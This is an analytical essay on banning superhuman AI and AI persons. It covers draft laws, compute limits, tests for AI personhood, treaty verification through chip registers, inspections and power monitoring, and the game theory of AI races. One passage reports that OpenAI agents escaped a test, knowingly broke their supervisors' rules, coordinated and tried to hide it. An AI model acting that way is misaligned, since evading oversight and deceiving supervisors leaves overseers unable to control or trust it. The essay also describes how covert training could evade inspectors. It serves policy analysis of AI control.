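The same clauses could apply to people trying to protect the public. A security company might train a model to break into hospital computers without human help, so that hospitals could repair the weaknesses before criminals found them. This is an activity designed to improve a precursor skill, and under the draft an intention to produce benefits is no defence. On a literal reading, the company's directors could face life in prison. An exemption for licensed security research would solve this case, but the exempt model would be just as dangerous if somebody stole it.

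### Banning a capacity or an activity

The American bill would outlaw any system that could automate AI research, even if nobody used it for that. ControlAI's draft would ban automating the research, but only when the AI helps set the goals or methods and no person has approved them before each important stage. A British company could therefore let AI write most of its code, as Anthropic does, if people approved the plans.

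Some safety research would still be illegal. In the study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner described earlier, AI agents invented training methods that made other models behave better. If nobody approved each method before the agents tried it, the experiment would fit the draft's description of a banned accelerant. The researchers could require approval at every stage, but the agents would then lose much of the speed that made them useful.

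Approval is also easy to fake. An employee could click "approve" on 200 experiments in a morning without understanding any of them. Under the draft's definition of precursor skills, human involvement that is "nominal or perfunctory" doesn't count, but the draft has no such rule for automated research. Adding the same words there would help, although a court would still have to decide how much an engineer must understand for an approval to count.

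A ban on a capacity avoids this loophole because it applies no matter who carried out each step. But a developer can't easily remove one ability and keep related ones. A model that can find errors in an accountant's spreadsheet, for example, can probably also find errors in a training program. A ban on an activity would block fewer useful models, but it is harder to enforce when the activity takes place on a company's own computers.

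Casar seems to have recognized that the broad bill covers a lot, and in November he suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement alone. Reason objects that the September bill uses the term only once and never defines it. A narrow law would have to specify how much of the work an AI must do without people to count as recursive self-improvement. Current practice is somewhere between an AI suggesting one change to its successor's code, which hardly counts, and a system designing, training and testing its successor alone, which plainly does.

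ControlAI's central definition can also miss a system that gains power because people defer to it. Suppose ministers come to rely on an AI adviser whose reasoning they can't follow, and over ten years they stop rejecting its advice. The adviser has taken over much of the government's work without overpowering anyone, and a prosecutor would struggle to show serious damage to national security. The American definition would cover the adviser if the adviser outperformed people in most domains. It would also cover a superhuman system with no access to power, which may be the right result for someone who thinks such a system would soon gain power.

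### Why a compute limit ages

A limit on training compute avoids many of these arguments. Developers can calculate the number of operations before training starts, and nobody has to define intelligence. This is why lawmakers keep using such limits. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have applied to models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million.

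A given number of operations doesn't correspond to a fixed level of ability. If the computing power needed for a given performance halves every eight months, as Carlsmith estimates, a developer could now match GPT-4, released in March 2023, with about a fiftieth of its roughly 10²⁵ operations, far below the American bill's limit. But an old model of GPT-4's size would still legally count as advanced AI, even though much smaller models now outperform it.

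To keep covering the same abilities, a regulator would have to cut the limit by almost two thirds every year, from 10²⁵ to about 5 × 10²² after five years. By then it would be regulating many more developers, most of them doing nothing dangerous. If it left the limit unchanged, increasingly capable systems would fall below it.

Training is also only part of what makes a system capable. If all of OpenAI's 10,000 agents worked for the full 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem, they did about a century of continuous work between them. None of that work would count towards a limit on training. Aguirre has proposed a second limit, on how many operations per second a model may perform while it runs. This would apply to a single very fast system. To apply it to the 10,000 agents, regulators would have to treat the whole group as one system, and its owner could spread the group across several data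 centres and claim that it was many systems.

A developer could also train a small model on the answers of a large one. If training the small model took 9 × 10²⁴ operations, it would be under the limit, although much of its ability came from a model far over the limit. The limit would also cover a weather model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ operations, although that model might only be able to forecast the weather.

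In March Sanders had introduced an even cruder measure, a bill in the U.S. Senate (2026) to stop construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI. A planning officer can recognise a data centre without a theory of intelligence. But the ban would also stop a new data centre meant for hospital records, and it would not limit what the owners of existing ones could train.

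Compute is therefore a poor way to define superhuman AI, but a fairly good way to choose which models to examine more closely. A law could require every developer above a certain number of operations to submit its model for tests, and regulators could use the results to decide what happens next. It could also require tests for smaller models that do unusually well on a list of dangerous tasks. Most developers of weather-forecasting models would then not face prosecution. But developers would not know in advance whether a finished model would be legal, so they could spend a great deal of money on one that failed the tests.

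### A legal test for AI persons

ControlAI's draft has no clause about sentience or personhood, so it would allow the clerk described at the start, an AI with ordinary abilities, lasting projects and a sense of fairness. The American bill might ban the clerk by accident. An AI person could presumably deceive humans, since anyone who can keep a promise can also make one falsely, and it might also be able to change its own functions, depending on how broadly a court read that phrase in the bill. But the bill would ban the clerk as a danger to people, and would not protect it if somebody built it anyway.

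A law against creating AI persons would need its own test. One possible test is the list of 14 "indicator properties" that Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues drew from scientific theories of consciousness in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The indicators include a global workspace, the ability of a system to monitor how reliable its perceptions are, and learning to pursue goals from feedback. The more indicators a system has, the more seriously people should take the possibility that it is conscious. The researchers thought no AI system of the time was a strong candidate for consciousness, but they saw no obvious technical obstacle to building a system with the indicators.

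Scientists can use such a list to adjust their confidence that a system is conscious, but a criminal court needs a definite threshold. If the law banned systems with eight of the indicators, developers would build systems with seven. A system with eight indicators drawn from several competing theories might also satisfy none of those theories. All 14 indicators rest on the assumption that the right kind of computation is enough for consciousness, which Anil Seth denies.

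Even a perfect test of consciousness would not be a test of personhood. In *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025), the computer scientist Francis Rhys Ward proposes three conditions for an AI to be a person. It must have agency, meaning roughly that it has beliefs and goals and acts on them. It must have a theory of mind, so that it can understand what others believe and want. It must also be self-aware, which includes knowing facts about itself and being able to reflect on its own goals. Ward examined whether language models met these conditions and found the evidence surprisingly inconclusive.

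Ward presents his three conditions for personhood as necessary, so a system that lacks any one of them is not a person, and a law could safely permit it. A system that meets all three may or may not be a person, so a court could not use the conditions to establish personhood. They could therefore serve as the kind of one-sided test that Yudkowsky wanted.

The test may not clear the systems companies most want to sell. The agents that escaped from OpenAI's test in July pursued a goal for days. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that they acknowledged to one another that they were breaking their supervisors' rules, and tried to hide it. One of the messages released by Bernie Sanders's Senate office reads, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." On the surface, the agents showed agency, awareness of other minds, and some reflection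 on their own position. Few philosophers would call them persons on that evidence, since a model trained on millions of human conversations can produce such sentences without meaning them. But a developer would struggle to prove that its agents clearly lacked one of Ward's conditions.

### Asking the machine

An alternative is to ask the AI, but its answer may be unreliable. People usually accept each other's reports of pain, partly because other people are built as they are. Language models learn to talk from human writing, which is full of such reports, and their makers then train them further in how to talk about themselves. A model's claim to be suffering may therefore be repeated from human writing, while a denial may reflect what the company wanted it to say.

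In 2017 the philosopher Susan Schneider and the astrophysicist Edwin Turner suggested testing an AI for consciousness by keeping it away from human writing on the subject, then seeing whether it could still grasp ideas such as leaving one's body or surviving death. If it could, it could hardly have copied them. Today's leading models are trained on much of the internet, so the test can't be used on them. A developer could train a model without the relevant texts, but removing them all would be hard because people also describe feelings in novels, medical notes and product reviews.

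Ethan Perez and Robert Long proposed a different method in *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports* (2023). Researchers would train a model to answer questions about itself whose answers they could check, such as how it would respond to a given request. If it also became accurate on new kinds of questions, its answers about experience might deserve more trust.

There is some evidence that models can report on themselves. In 2025 Anthropic's Jack Lindsey inserted the pattern of activity for a particular concept into Claude models and asked whether they noticed anything unusual. The best of them detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. They couldn't have learned the answer from their training data, because the researchers chose and inserted the concept during the experiment. But reports that miss the concept about 80% of the time would be of little use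 to a court, and noticing a concept is very different from feeling pain.

Legal consequences would make the reports even less reliable. If a company lost its product whenever the model claimed to be conscious, the company would have a strong reason to train the model not to say so. A company selling artificial friends might instead train its models to claim consciousness. A legislature could reduce this problem by requiring developers to keep a copy of each model from before it learned to describe itself, and to let outside testers examine that copy. The early copy would still have learned from human writing, but its developer would not yet have trained it to give a legally convenient answer.

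It is probably better to regulate how developers build these systems, as in the proposed trigger based on lasting memory, freedom to choose goals and training to care about the future. Inspectors could look for these features in design documents and training data without settling what a person is. Memory and some freedom to choose goals are already useful in ordinary agents, so a ban on either alone would cover too many systems. Training a system to care about its own survival has fewer ordinary uses. The rule would miss a person who emerged in some other way. The main reason to think such cases would be rare is Howells-Whitaker and Lazar's view that somebody would probably have to design for personhood.

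### State laws against AI personhood

Several American states already have laws about AI personhood, and none of them requires a court to test what a machine can think or feel. Idaho passed one in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. Utah's law forbids government bodies to recognise legal personhood in AI, bodies of water, plants, animals, the weather and astronomical objects.

House Bill 469, introduced in Ohio in 2025, goes further and would declare AI systems "nonsentient", stop them from owning property or running companies, and stop people from marrying them. It would also make owners or users responsible for harm their systems do, which addresses the worry that companies will use an artificial "person" to avoid liability. A legislature can decide who may own a house or marry, but not whether a machine can suffer, and the bill's declaration would stay the same even if the evidence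 changed.

These laws apply only after somebody has made a system, so a company in Salt Lake City could try to build an AI person without breaking Utah's personhood law. If it succeeded, no state agency could recognise the system as a person.

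## Could other countries' compliance be checked?

A country's police can't search companies abroad, so governments that agreed to a ban would need verification, a way to check that the others are keeping to it. Most proposals focus on specialised AI chips, because training a leading model takes thousands of them and a great deal of electricity, whereas the model itself is a file that anyone can copy and hide.

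### Two draft treaties

Andrea Miotti of ControlAI wrote an early draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), while at the AI company Conjecture. Under it, states would ban civilian and military AI trained with more than 10²⁴ operations. Developers training AI with between 10²¹ and 10²⁴ operations would have to show that they had proper safeguards. The states would review the limits at least once a year and could lift the ban once a new agency had compelling evidence that it could build superintelligence safely.

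The draft has few ways to detect cheating. Each state would report how many advanced chips it had and where they were, but the rules for outside investigators would depend on later talks. A state that reported only half its chips might not be caught.

The draft that MIRI published in November 2025 is mostly about verification. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, set three limits on training:

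- Nobody could train a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations.
- Nobody could give an existing model more than 10²³ operations of further training.
- Any run above 10²² would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who would check that it used only approved techniques.

Owners would also have to move any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s into a monitored building. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit of computing power, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Under the draft, anyone who breaks the training limits without permission is presumed to be trying to build superintelligence, so inspectors wouldn't have to prove what a developer intended.

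The United States and China would run the agreement together. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes "challenge inspections", in which neutral inspectors visit a suspicious site at short notice. It has the two countries' council approve these inspections by unanimous consensus. Taken literally, this would let either country block an inspection of itself, so the final text would need to rule that out.

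### How many chips a forbidden run needs

The American bill's pause would apply at 10²⁵ operations. A chip that does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of an H100's maximum, does about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ in a day. At that rate, a run of 10²⁵ operations takes about 290,000 chip-days, which a developer could complete by using 2,900 chips for 100 days.

The table also shows how much power the chips would use. It assumes 1.6 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and the rest of the server, based on figures in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026).

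| Operations | Chips needed for 100 days | Average power | American homes using as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ | 290,000 | 470 megawatts | 390,000 |
| 10²⁶ | 29,000 | 47 megawatts | 39,000 |
| 10²⁵ | 2,900 | 4.7 megawatts | 3,900 |
| 10²⁴ | 290 | 470 kilowatts | 390 |
| 10²³ | 29 | 47 kilowatts | 39 |

Compute limits have to fall as algorithms improve. After a tenfold gain in efficiency, a developer could produce the same model using the resources in the next row down, so a limit of 10²⁵ would have to fall to 10²⁴, and inspectors would have to look for groups of 290 chips instead of 2,900. Scher and colleagues cite a historical gain of about threefold a year. At that rate, a tenfold gain takes a little over two years.

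They would therefore also restrict research on more efficient training, though they say restricting research is normally a bad idea. In 2025, they estimated that only thousands or tens of thousands of people had the skills to do this research, few enough that governments could interview many of them and protect those who report violations. AI agents can now do some of the research, so a secret group might need fewer people.

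A higher limit is easier to enforce but allows more dangerous models. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reviews eight proposals, four of which would ban training above a limit. Those limits range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷. A run that exceeded the highest limit in 100 days would use as much electricity as a large city's homes, while one that exceeded the lowest could fit in an ordinary commercial building.

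MIRI's cluster limit helps enforce its limit on new models, because 16 chips would take about five years to do 10²⁴ operations. But they could do 10²³, the most the draft allows for further training of an existing model, in six months. Someone with a small, legal cluster could therefore train a strong existing model up to that limit without an inspector ever knowing.

### From the chip factory to the register

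New chips should be the easiest to track. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all of those chips. Three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need. Inspectors at these few factories could record each chip as it left and follow it to a monitored data centre. If tracking failed, governments could stop production.

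Taiwan's disputed status complicates inspections, but its nuclear sites offer a precedent. Taiwan isn't a party to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, yet it lets international inspectors into those sites under an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for chip factories.

No international register of AI chips exists in 2026, and without one, many chips go missing through smuggling. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, in breach of American export controls. Its middle estimate is 660,000, enough to complete more than 200 simultaneous runs of 10²⁵ operations each in 100 days.

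Investigators can trace some of this trade afterwards. C4ADS (2026), which investigates illicit networks, used trade records to identify 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China. They were worth about $13.4 million, a tiny part of the trade Epoch AI describes.

A register of new chips would also miss those already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. But it has matched only 15% of the chips to specific buildings. Its search covered only large sites and relied on public sources, so governments could probably do much better.

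The AI Futures Project, whose Plan A would slow AI development through a deal between the United States and China, is more optimistic. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the project thinks inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips, mostly because the chips are in enormous data centres or their makers kept sales records.

### Inside a declared data centre

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to find out what the chips are doing. They could start by comparing the building with its plans to check for hidden rooms, as IAEA inspectors do at nuclear sites. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) recommends this along with cameras that would show whether anyone had moved or tampered with the chips. Both methods are routine elsewhere, but neither can show which program a chip is running.

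Inspectors could check a declared training run by taking a saved copy of the model from partway through, repeating a short stretch of the training, and comparing the result with the next saved copy. If the developer had lied about the data or the method, the two wouldn't match. The inspectors would also have to account for all the chips' time. If a site ran 1,000 chips for 100 days, but the declared work accounted for only 70,000 of the 100,000 chip-days, the missing 30,000 would be enough for a secret run of 10²⁴ operations.

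A site that claims to be serving customers is harder to check, because some training gives the chips much the same work. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model makes many attempts at a task, which is similar to answering many customers' questions. Inspectors could rerun a random sample of the site's outputs to see whether the chips were answering the declared requests. They could also limit the connections between machines so that large training runs would be very slow. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* estimates that such measures would take about a year to set up.

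Chips could eventually do some of this checking by keeping a secure record of their work or being unable to run without a licence. MIRI's *Summary* (March 2026) of verification methods still treats secure chips as a subject for research, and suggests that a separate monitoring device might be easier to build because it would have less to do. An owner with physical access could try to tamper with either. For now, monitoring would depend heavily on human inspectors, and MIRI's draft would require a site to shut down if they couldn't verify what it was doing.

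The equipment would be cheap compared with the data centres. Rodriguez and Cox, in their summary of an interview about Plan A, put the cost at less than $10 billion initially, plus perhaps 0.1% to 1% of the price of each new data centre. Time is the bigger problem for a halt held in reserve. If governments began building the equipment only after the trigger, they would have to trust one another for the first year or two, when the danger had just become clear.

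### Searching for hidden sites

Satellites can find large data centres without the host country's permission, mainly because their cooling equipment is distinctive. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a program that found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample of images and missed four smaller ones. Ten megawatts is enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. A site with 1,000 would have coolers like those on hospitals and supermarkets, and one with 100 would fit in a 12-metre container. A developer could therefore complete a run of 10²⁵ operations in 100 days at a site too small for satellites to find reliably.

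Electricity meters can detect much smaller sites. Parshall calculates that 16 H100s use about as much power as 20 American homes and, unlike most businesses, use it all night. In a sample of 796 large buildings, only six had such steady demand. Utilities already look for this sort of pattern. By the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year, at sites that Parshall estimates each used about as much power as 16 H100s. The utility compared the electricity it sent down each line with the amount its customers' meters recorded, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80%.

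However, a small site could generate its own electricity or share a meter with a factory that used far more. A bigger limitation is that investigators need data from the local utility. American officials could probably use this method to catch an American company that was cheating. But if the Chinese government ran a secret project, it could falsify the records before foreign inspectors saw them, and the American government could do the same to Chinese inspectors.

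Random inspections would make it riskier to hide a project. Suppose a country has 100,000 buildings that could each conceal 16 chips. A project that wanted to do 10²⁵ operations in 100 days would need about 180 of these buildings, even if splitting up the work didn't slow it down. Inspectors who visited 1,650 buildings at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one site. If training became ten times as efficient, the project would need only 18 sites, and inspectors would have to visit about 15,000 buildings to have the same chance. Parshall finds that in many cases the number of inspections needed would be similar to the 30,000 or so that America's workplace-safety agency carries out each year.

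Insiders may be the best source of information. If 200 people worked on a secret project and each had a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, there would be an 87% chance that at least one reported it that year. With ten people, the chance falls to about 10%. These numbers are only a rough guide, because colleagues influence one another and a government could threaten their families. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates spies, leaks and interviews as usable within a year. Intelligence agencies already have spies, but no treaty yet gives an AI engineer somewhere safe to report a foreign government's violation.

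A project hidden in an unusual location might still be discovered. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that a seabed data center with the equivalent of 100,000 H100 chips is technically possible, but would be extremely hard to operate because large training runs need so much hands-on repair. The ships and divers it needed might also reveal it. A data center in a disused mine would be easier to maintain, however, and its builders could pass off the construction as ordinary mining.

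### Splitting, renting and copying

Developers used to need all their chips in one place, because the chips had to exchange results constantly. With newer methods, each site can train its own copy of a model and exchange results with the others only occasionally. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, warn that this makes training harder to detect and to shut down.

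MIRI's original draft already banned splitting a run to avoid the limits, but violations were hard to prove because the owner of a small site could deny that it was part of anything larger. In April 2026 MIRI therefore revised its definition of a cluster to include any set of chips with more than 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory, the amount in 16 H100s. Each site has to hold a whole copy of the model, so the memory limit restricts the model's size. According to MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), the change nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a leading model and requires five times as many sites. MIRI expects such a project to need tens of thousands of sites, with technicians visiting each one, and thinks somebody would reveal it. This argument is persuasive for the largest models, but less so for a smaller model that better algorithms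 had made just as dangerous.

A developer can also rent chips in another country. A register might show 3,000 chips in a Malaysian data centre without showing that a company in Beijing was using them. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives an estimate of 2.7 million H100-equivalents for China's computing power, including capacity that Chinese companies rent from Western providers. In a companion piece, ChinaTalk argues that data centres need to identify their customers, much as banks do. The law firm Morrison Foerster reports that since November 19, 2026, a US rule has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The rule helps with American chips, but a customer could still hide behind a shell company or divide its work among several providers.

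Training on a stronger model's answers is even harder to detect, because collecting the answers looks like ordinary use. The Next Web reported in September that three US security agencies had accused six Chinese AI companies of training on American models' answers on an industrial scale. Such copying would mostly spread existing abilities, so it threatens a ban on superhuman AI less than a rule about who may have today's best models. But it would still give a secret project a much better start.

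Anyone can get that start for free by downloading an open-weight model. In December 2026 Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best of these models, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on public sale. The gap varies by ability. In October, Epoch AI had estimated it at six to seven months for hacking. Nobody can recall a model after thousands of people have downloaded it, and a limit on training doesn't affect existing copies. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) concludes that if developers have already trained dangerous systems, governments need to control who runs them. That means monitoring many more chips, because a model can run on far fewer chips than it takes to train.

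The gap also limits how long governments have to impose a fallback halt. If a closed model shows a dangerous ability and the three-month gap holds, they have about three months before a model anyone can download has it too. In the earlier example of a halt, the commission took five months just to hear the evidence.

### How large a covert project could be

Koopmanschap and Barten think that about a million chips might remain unaccounted for after a thorough search of ownership records. That is a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster, and they think even 100,000 H100-equivalents would be hard to hide. But they can't rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents could do 10²⁴ operations in three days and 10²⁵ in a month, but would need eight years to reach 10²⁷.

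Plan A estimates that 1.5% of chips would go unfound, or about 300,000 of the 20.2 million. If these were H100s in one place, they could complete a run of 10²⁷ operations in about 100 days, but they would use as much electricity as a large power station produces. Satellites could see a site that large, and if the project split the chips among hundreds of smaller sites, employees could report them.

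Rodriguez and Cox say a covert project on smuggled chips couldn't keep pace with the projects that inspectors could see. That is reassuring under Plan A, because the open projects would keep improving and could probably stay ahead. Under a complete halt, the open projects would stop improving, so even a slow covert project would eventually overtake them. Scher and colleagues therefore care about the absolute number of hidden chips, regardless of their share of the world's total. Enforcing a complete halt would require much better detection than enforcing a slowdown.

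Parshall aims for inspectors to find a project within two years. He assumes that under an agreement, better chips, better methods and more money would together make training about 60% more productive each year. At that rate, nobody should start a run that takes more than about two years, because a project that started later would finish first. He calculates that completing 10²⁷ operations in two years would take about 20,000 H100s, though at the slower rate per chip in the table above it would take closer to 40,000. Only about 50 industrial sites in the United States use enough power to conceal even 20,000, and inspectors could visit all of them in a few months.

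Two years is far too slow for smaller runs. If a site began a 100-day run and inspectors found it four months later, the model would already exist, and its owner could have copied it to another country. Inspectors can watch someone destroy an illegal missile, but they couldn't be sure they had found every copy of a model. These estimates also come from calculations and searches for ordinary data centres and stolen electricity. No public study has tested the whole system against a government trying to hide an AI project.

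### Why a chip count wouldn't reveal a person

A ban on AI persons would be much harder to verify, because making one might take very little computing power. The bookkeeping clerk described at the start could be an open-weight model with a lasting memory and some extra training. If that training took 10²¹ operations, 16 chips could do it in less than two days, and MIRI's draft wouldn't require anyone to report it.

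Even at a monitored site, inspectors couldn't tell from meters and cameras what a model was being trained to do. A company could use the same chips, method and amount of electricity to teach a model to care about its own survival as to teach it to reconcile invoices. The difference would be in the training data and the software around the model. If inspectors had to check these for every small project that gave a chatbot a memory, they would have to visit universities, start-ups and hobbyists all over the world.

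Governments could test each other's models. MIRI's March summary suggests running mutually approved tests inside a sealed part of a chip, which could prove that the tested model was the one in use. The testers would still need to know what to look for. A government that believed only living things could be conscious might build a machine that others considered a person, and sincerely report that it had kept the ban. Inspectors can settle a disagreement about how many chips are in a building by counting them, but no inspection could settle a disagreement about whether the machine is a person.

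The best evidence would probably come from company insiders and from products. An engineer would know whether the company had trained a system to care about its own future, and might have emails that prove it. If a company sold artificial friends, a foreign inspector could buy one and study its behavior over several months. A private experiment with a few employees and no customers might never be discovered.

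A surprise inspection could also harm the AI person it was meant to find. A company that heard inspectors were coming might delete an illegal system to destroy the evidence, which would kill the system if it was a person. A treaty could make this less likely by reducing the penalty for any developer that declared such a system and put it safely into storage.

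## Would states agree to a ban and keep to it?

A government that expects to gain by building superhuman AI may not want a ban, even though inspectors can tell it whether its rivals are cheating. Whether a ban could last depends on what each country would gain by breaking it and what it expects the others to do.

### A choice for two countries

Suppose two countries can each either build superhuman AI or stop. If only one builds it, that country gains *V* and the other loses *W* by falling behind. Whether one country builds it or both do, there is a chance *p* that people lose control, in which case each country loses *L*. If both build it and people keep control, neither gets ahead, so neither gains or loses. If both stop, nothing changes.

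If a country builds superhuman AI while its rival stops, it either loses control of the AI, with probability *p* and a loss of *L*, or wins and gains *V*. Its expected payoff is therefore (1 − *p*)*V* − *pL*. Stopping has a payoff of zero, so the country does better to stop if *p* is greater than *V*/(*V* + *L*). If losing control would be nine times as bad as winning would be good (*L* = 9*V*), stopping is better when *p* is above 10%.

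The table shows what one country can expect if *V* and *W* are both 10 and *L* is 90.

| | Rival stops | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Stop, 5% risk | 0 | −14 |
| Build, 5% risk | +5 | −4.5 |
| Stop, 20% risk | 0 | −26 |
| Build, 20% risk | −10 | −18 |

At a 5% risk, each country does better by building, whatever its rival does. Both therefore build and expect −4.5 each, although each would get 0 if both stopped. A promise to stop wouldn't help, because each would gain by breaking it.

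At a 20% risk, a country whose rival has stopped has no reason to build, so an agreement can hold. But a country whose rival is building should still build, because staying out would leave it behind without making it any safer. It is stable for both countries to stop or for both to build, and which happens depends on whether they trust each other to stop. On these numbers, a country should stop if it thinks its rival is at least 44% likely to stop too. That threshold is 63% if the risk is 15%, and 11% if the risk is 50%. If the risk is 20% but falling behind is three times as bad, the threshold rises from 44% to 71%.

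Even imperfect verification changes these figures a great deal. Suppose inspectors catch three out of four secret projects early enough for the other country to start building as well. A country that cheats then seldom gets ahead, so the risk at which stopping becomes worthwhile falls from 10% to less than 3%. At a 20% risk, the confidence each country needs falls from 44% to 11%. Inspections don't change the figures if they find a project only after it has finished.

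Governments act on their own estimates of the risk, which may differ. If one government puts the risk at 20% and the other at 5%, the second will build whatever the first does, and the first, knowing this, should build too. They may also disagree about the size of the loss. A government that thinks losing control would kill everyone might set *L* at 99 times *V*, and would want to stop at any risk above 1%. One that expects something closer to a very bad industrial accident might set *L* at three times *V*, and would keep building until the risk reached 25%.

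### A ban in each country's own interest

Some philosophers think a selfish government could have good reason to stop. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a more detailed model in which one country can be ahead of the other and a country that wins by racing has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. Anthony Aguirre, who campaigns for a ban, is one of the paper's seven authors.

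The paper's formulas compare how bad a catastrophe would be with how good winning safely would be. Suppose two countries are equally advanced, the winner takes everything, and there is moderate uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. Both countries race if a catastrophe would be less than about 0.8 times as bad as winning would be good. Between 0.8 and 2.2 times, each pauses if it trusts the other to pause. Above 2.2, each pauses even if the other races. With less uncertainty, rushing has more effect on who wins, and the two thresholds rise to about 1.6 and 8.9.

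A clear lead causes a different problem. Suppose the leader would win 80% of the time if both countries took the same care, and a catastrophe would be exactly as bad as winning would be good. The leader should then pause, since it will probably win anyway, but the country behind should race, because the leader's caution gives it a chance. Roussel and colleagues call this "Subversion". It suggests that the country in second place may be harder to persuade to pause than the one in first.

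However, a country that "pauses" in the model can still finish first, and if it does, it finishes safely. This is closer to careful development than to a ban, under which no country finishes. A government that accepted a real ban would avoid the danger but also give up the prize, so the model overstates how attractive a ban would be.

Roussel and colleagues chose the 15% figure to cover both human extinction and other catastrophes, such as a permanent loss of control. They say that median forecasts of extinction are often around 5%, but that researchers think the other catastrophes are considerably more likely. In the simple two-country model, where the threshold is 10%, a government that worried only about extinction would build, while one that counted every permanent loss of control might agree to stop.

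One paper argues that governments have begun to take the danger more seriously, citing the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023 and the national AI safety institutes that followed. This is only weak evidence that a ban is coming, because a government that intends to build superhuman AI also wants someone to test it. The paper's blog version, *The Selfish Moratorium*, from KU Leuven's Chair Ethics and AI, concedes that investment and competitive rhetoric suggest the major powers still expect to benefit from racing.

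The model also treats each country as one decision-maker. A president who will leave office in two years may care more about announcing a breakthrough than about a catastrophe that might happen under a successor. A company's owners may gain from a race that is bad for their country.

### Handing the lead to a rival

The usual objection to a moratorium is that rivals would ignore it. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, quoted by the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, wrote that a moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". He pointed to Eddie Wu, head of the Chinese company Alibaba, who had announced a plan to reach superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment.

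In the two-country model, if China will build regardless of what America does, America should build too. This is a good argument against America stopping alone, but it is an argument against both countries stopping together only if China would refuse to join a ban or would cheat without being caught in time.

It is uncertain whether China is racing to build superintelligence. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) find little sign in China's public words or behaviour that it is trying to get there first. They see less secrecy and fewer controls on technology than in the nuclear arms race. They note that the American government hasn't consistently acted as if it were racing either, since it has let Nvidia sell some powerful chips to China. They cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who thinks people and companies linked to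 the United States have created almost all of the narrative that China is racing, often because they gain from it.

China could take the lead after an American halt even if it isn't racing now. Its best open-weight model is only about three months behind the best American products, so a Chinese company could overtake them just by continuing its current work. Rendall and colleagues also warn that China may start racing if American officials keep insisting that a race is under way.

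Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should build up a lead and then use part of it for safety work. The lead could also help it press other countries to accept an international safety regime. Rendall and colleagues reply that China might attack before America finished, and that an American monopoly could help a dictator take power at home. They also see little interest in alignment from the Trump administration, which would decide how to use the lead. A lead of three months would also leave little time for safety work.

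They would rather the two countries worked together on safety research, which might succeed even if every attempt at a ban failed. This is sensible if both are going to build anyway. But in the two-country model, research that only partly succeeds could cause a ban to collapse. If it cut the risk from 20% to 8%, each country would again gain by building while the other stopped. Both would then build, with an expected payoff of −7.2 each, when they could have had 0 by waiting for the research to finish.

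A ban would be harder to agree on if more countries had to join. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 projects aiming at artificial general intelligence in 37 countries. If ten governments each had an independent 10% chance of deciding that the danger was exaggerated, there would be a 65% chance that at least one did. Most of those 72 projects had far too few chips to matter, but cheaper training would let more governments block a ban.

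### Threatening sabotage

Some people think rivals will restrain one another without a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a country close to dominating the world with AI should expect others to sabotage its project. They might begin by hacking the training run and end by bombing the data centre. The three call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

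The threat of sabotage deters the builder only if sabotage does more damage than stopping the attempt. At a 5% risk, building alone is worth +5 in the table. If sabotage stopped half of all attempts and did no other damage, an attempt would still be worth +2.5, and the builder would keep trying. If each successful attack also destroyed equipment worth 10, an attempt would be worth −2.5, and the builder would do better to stop.

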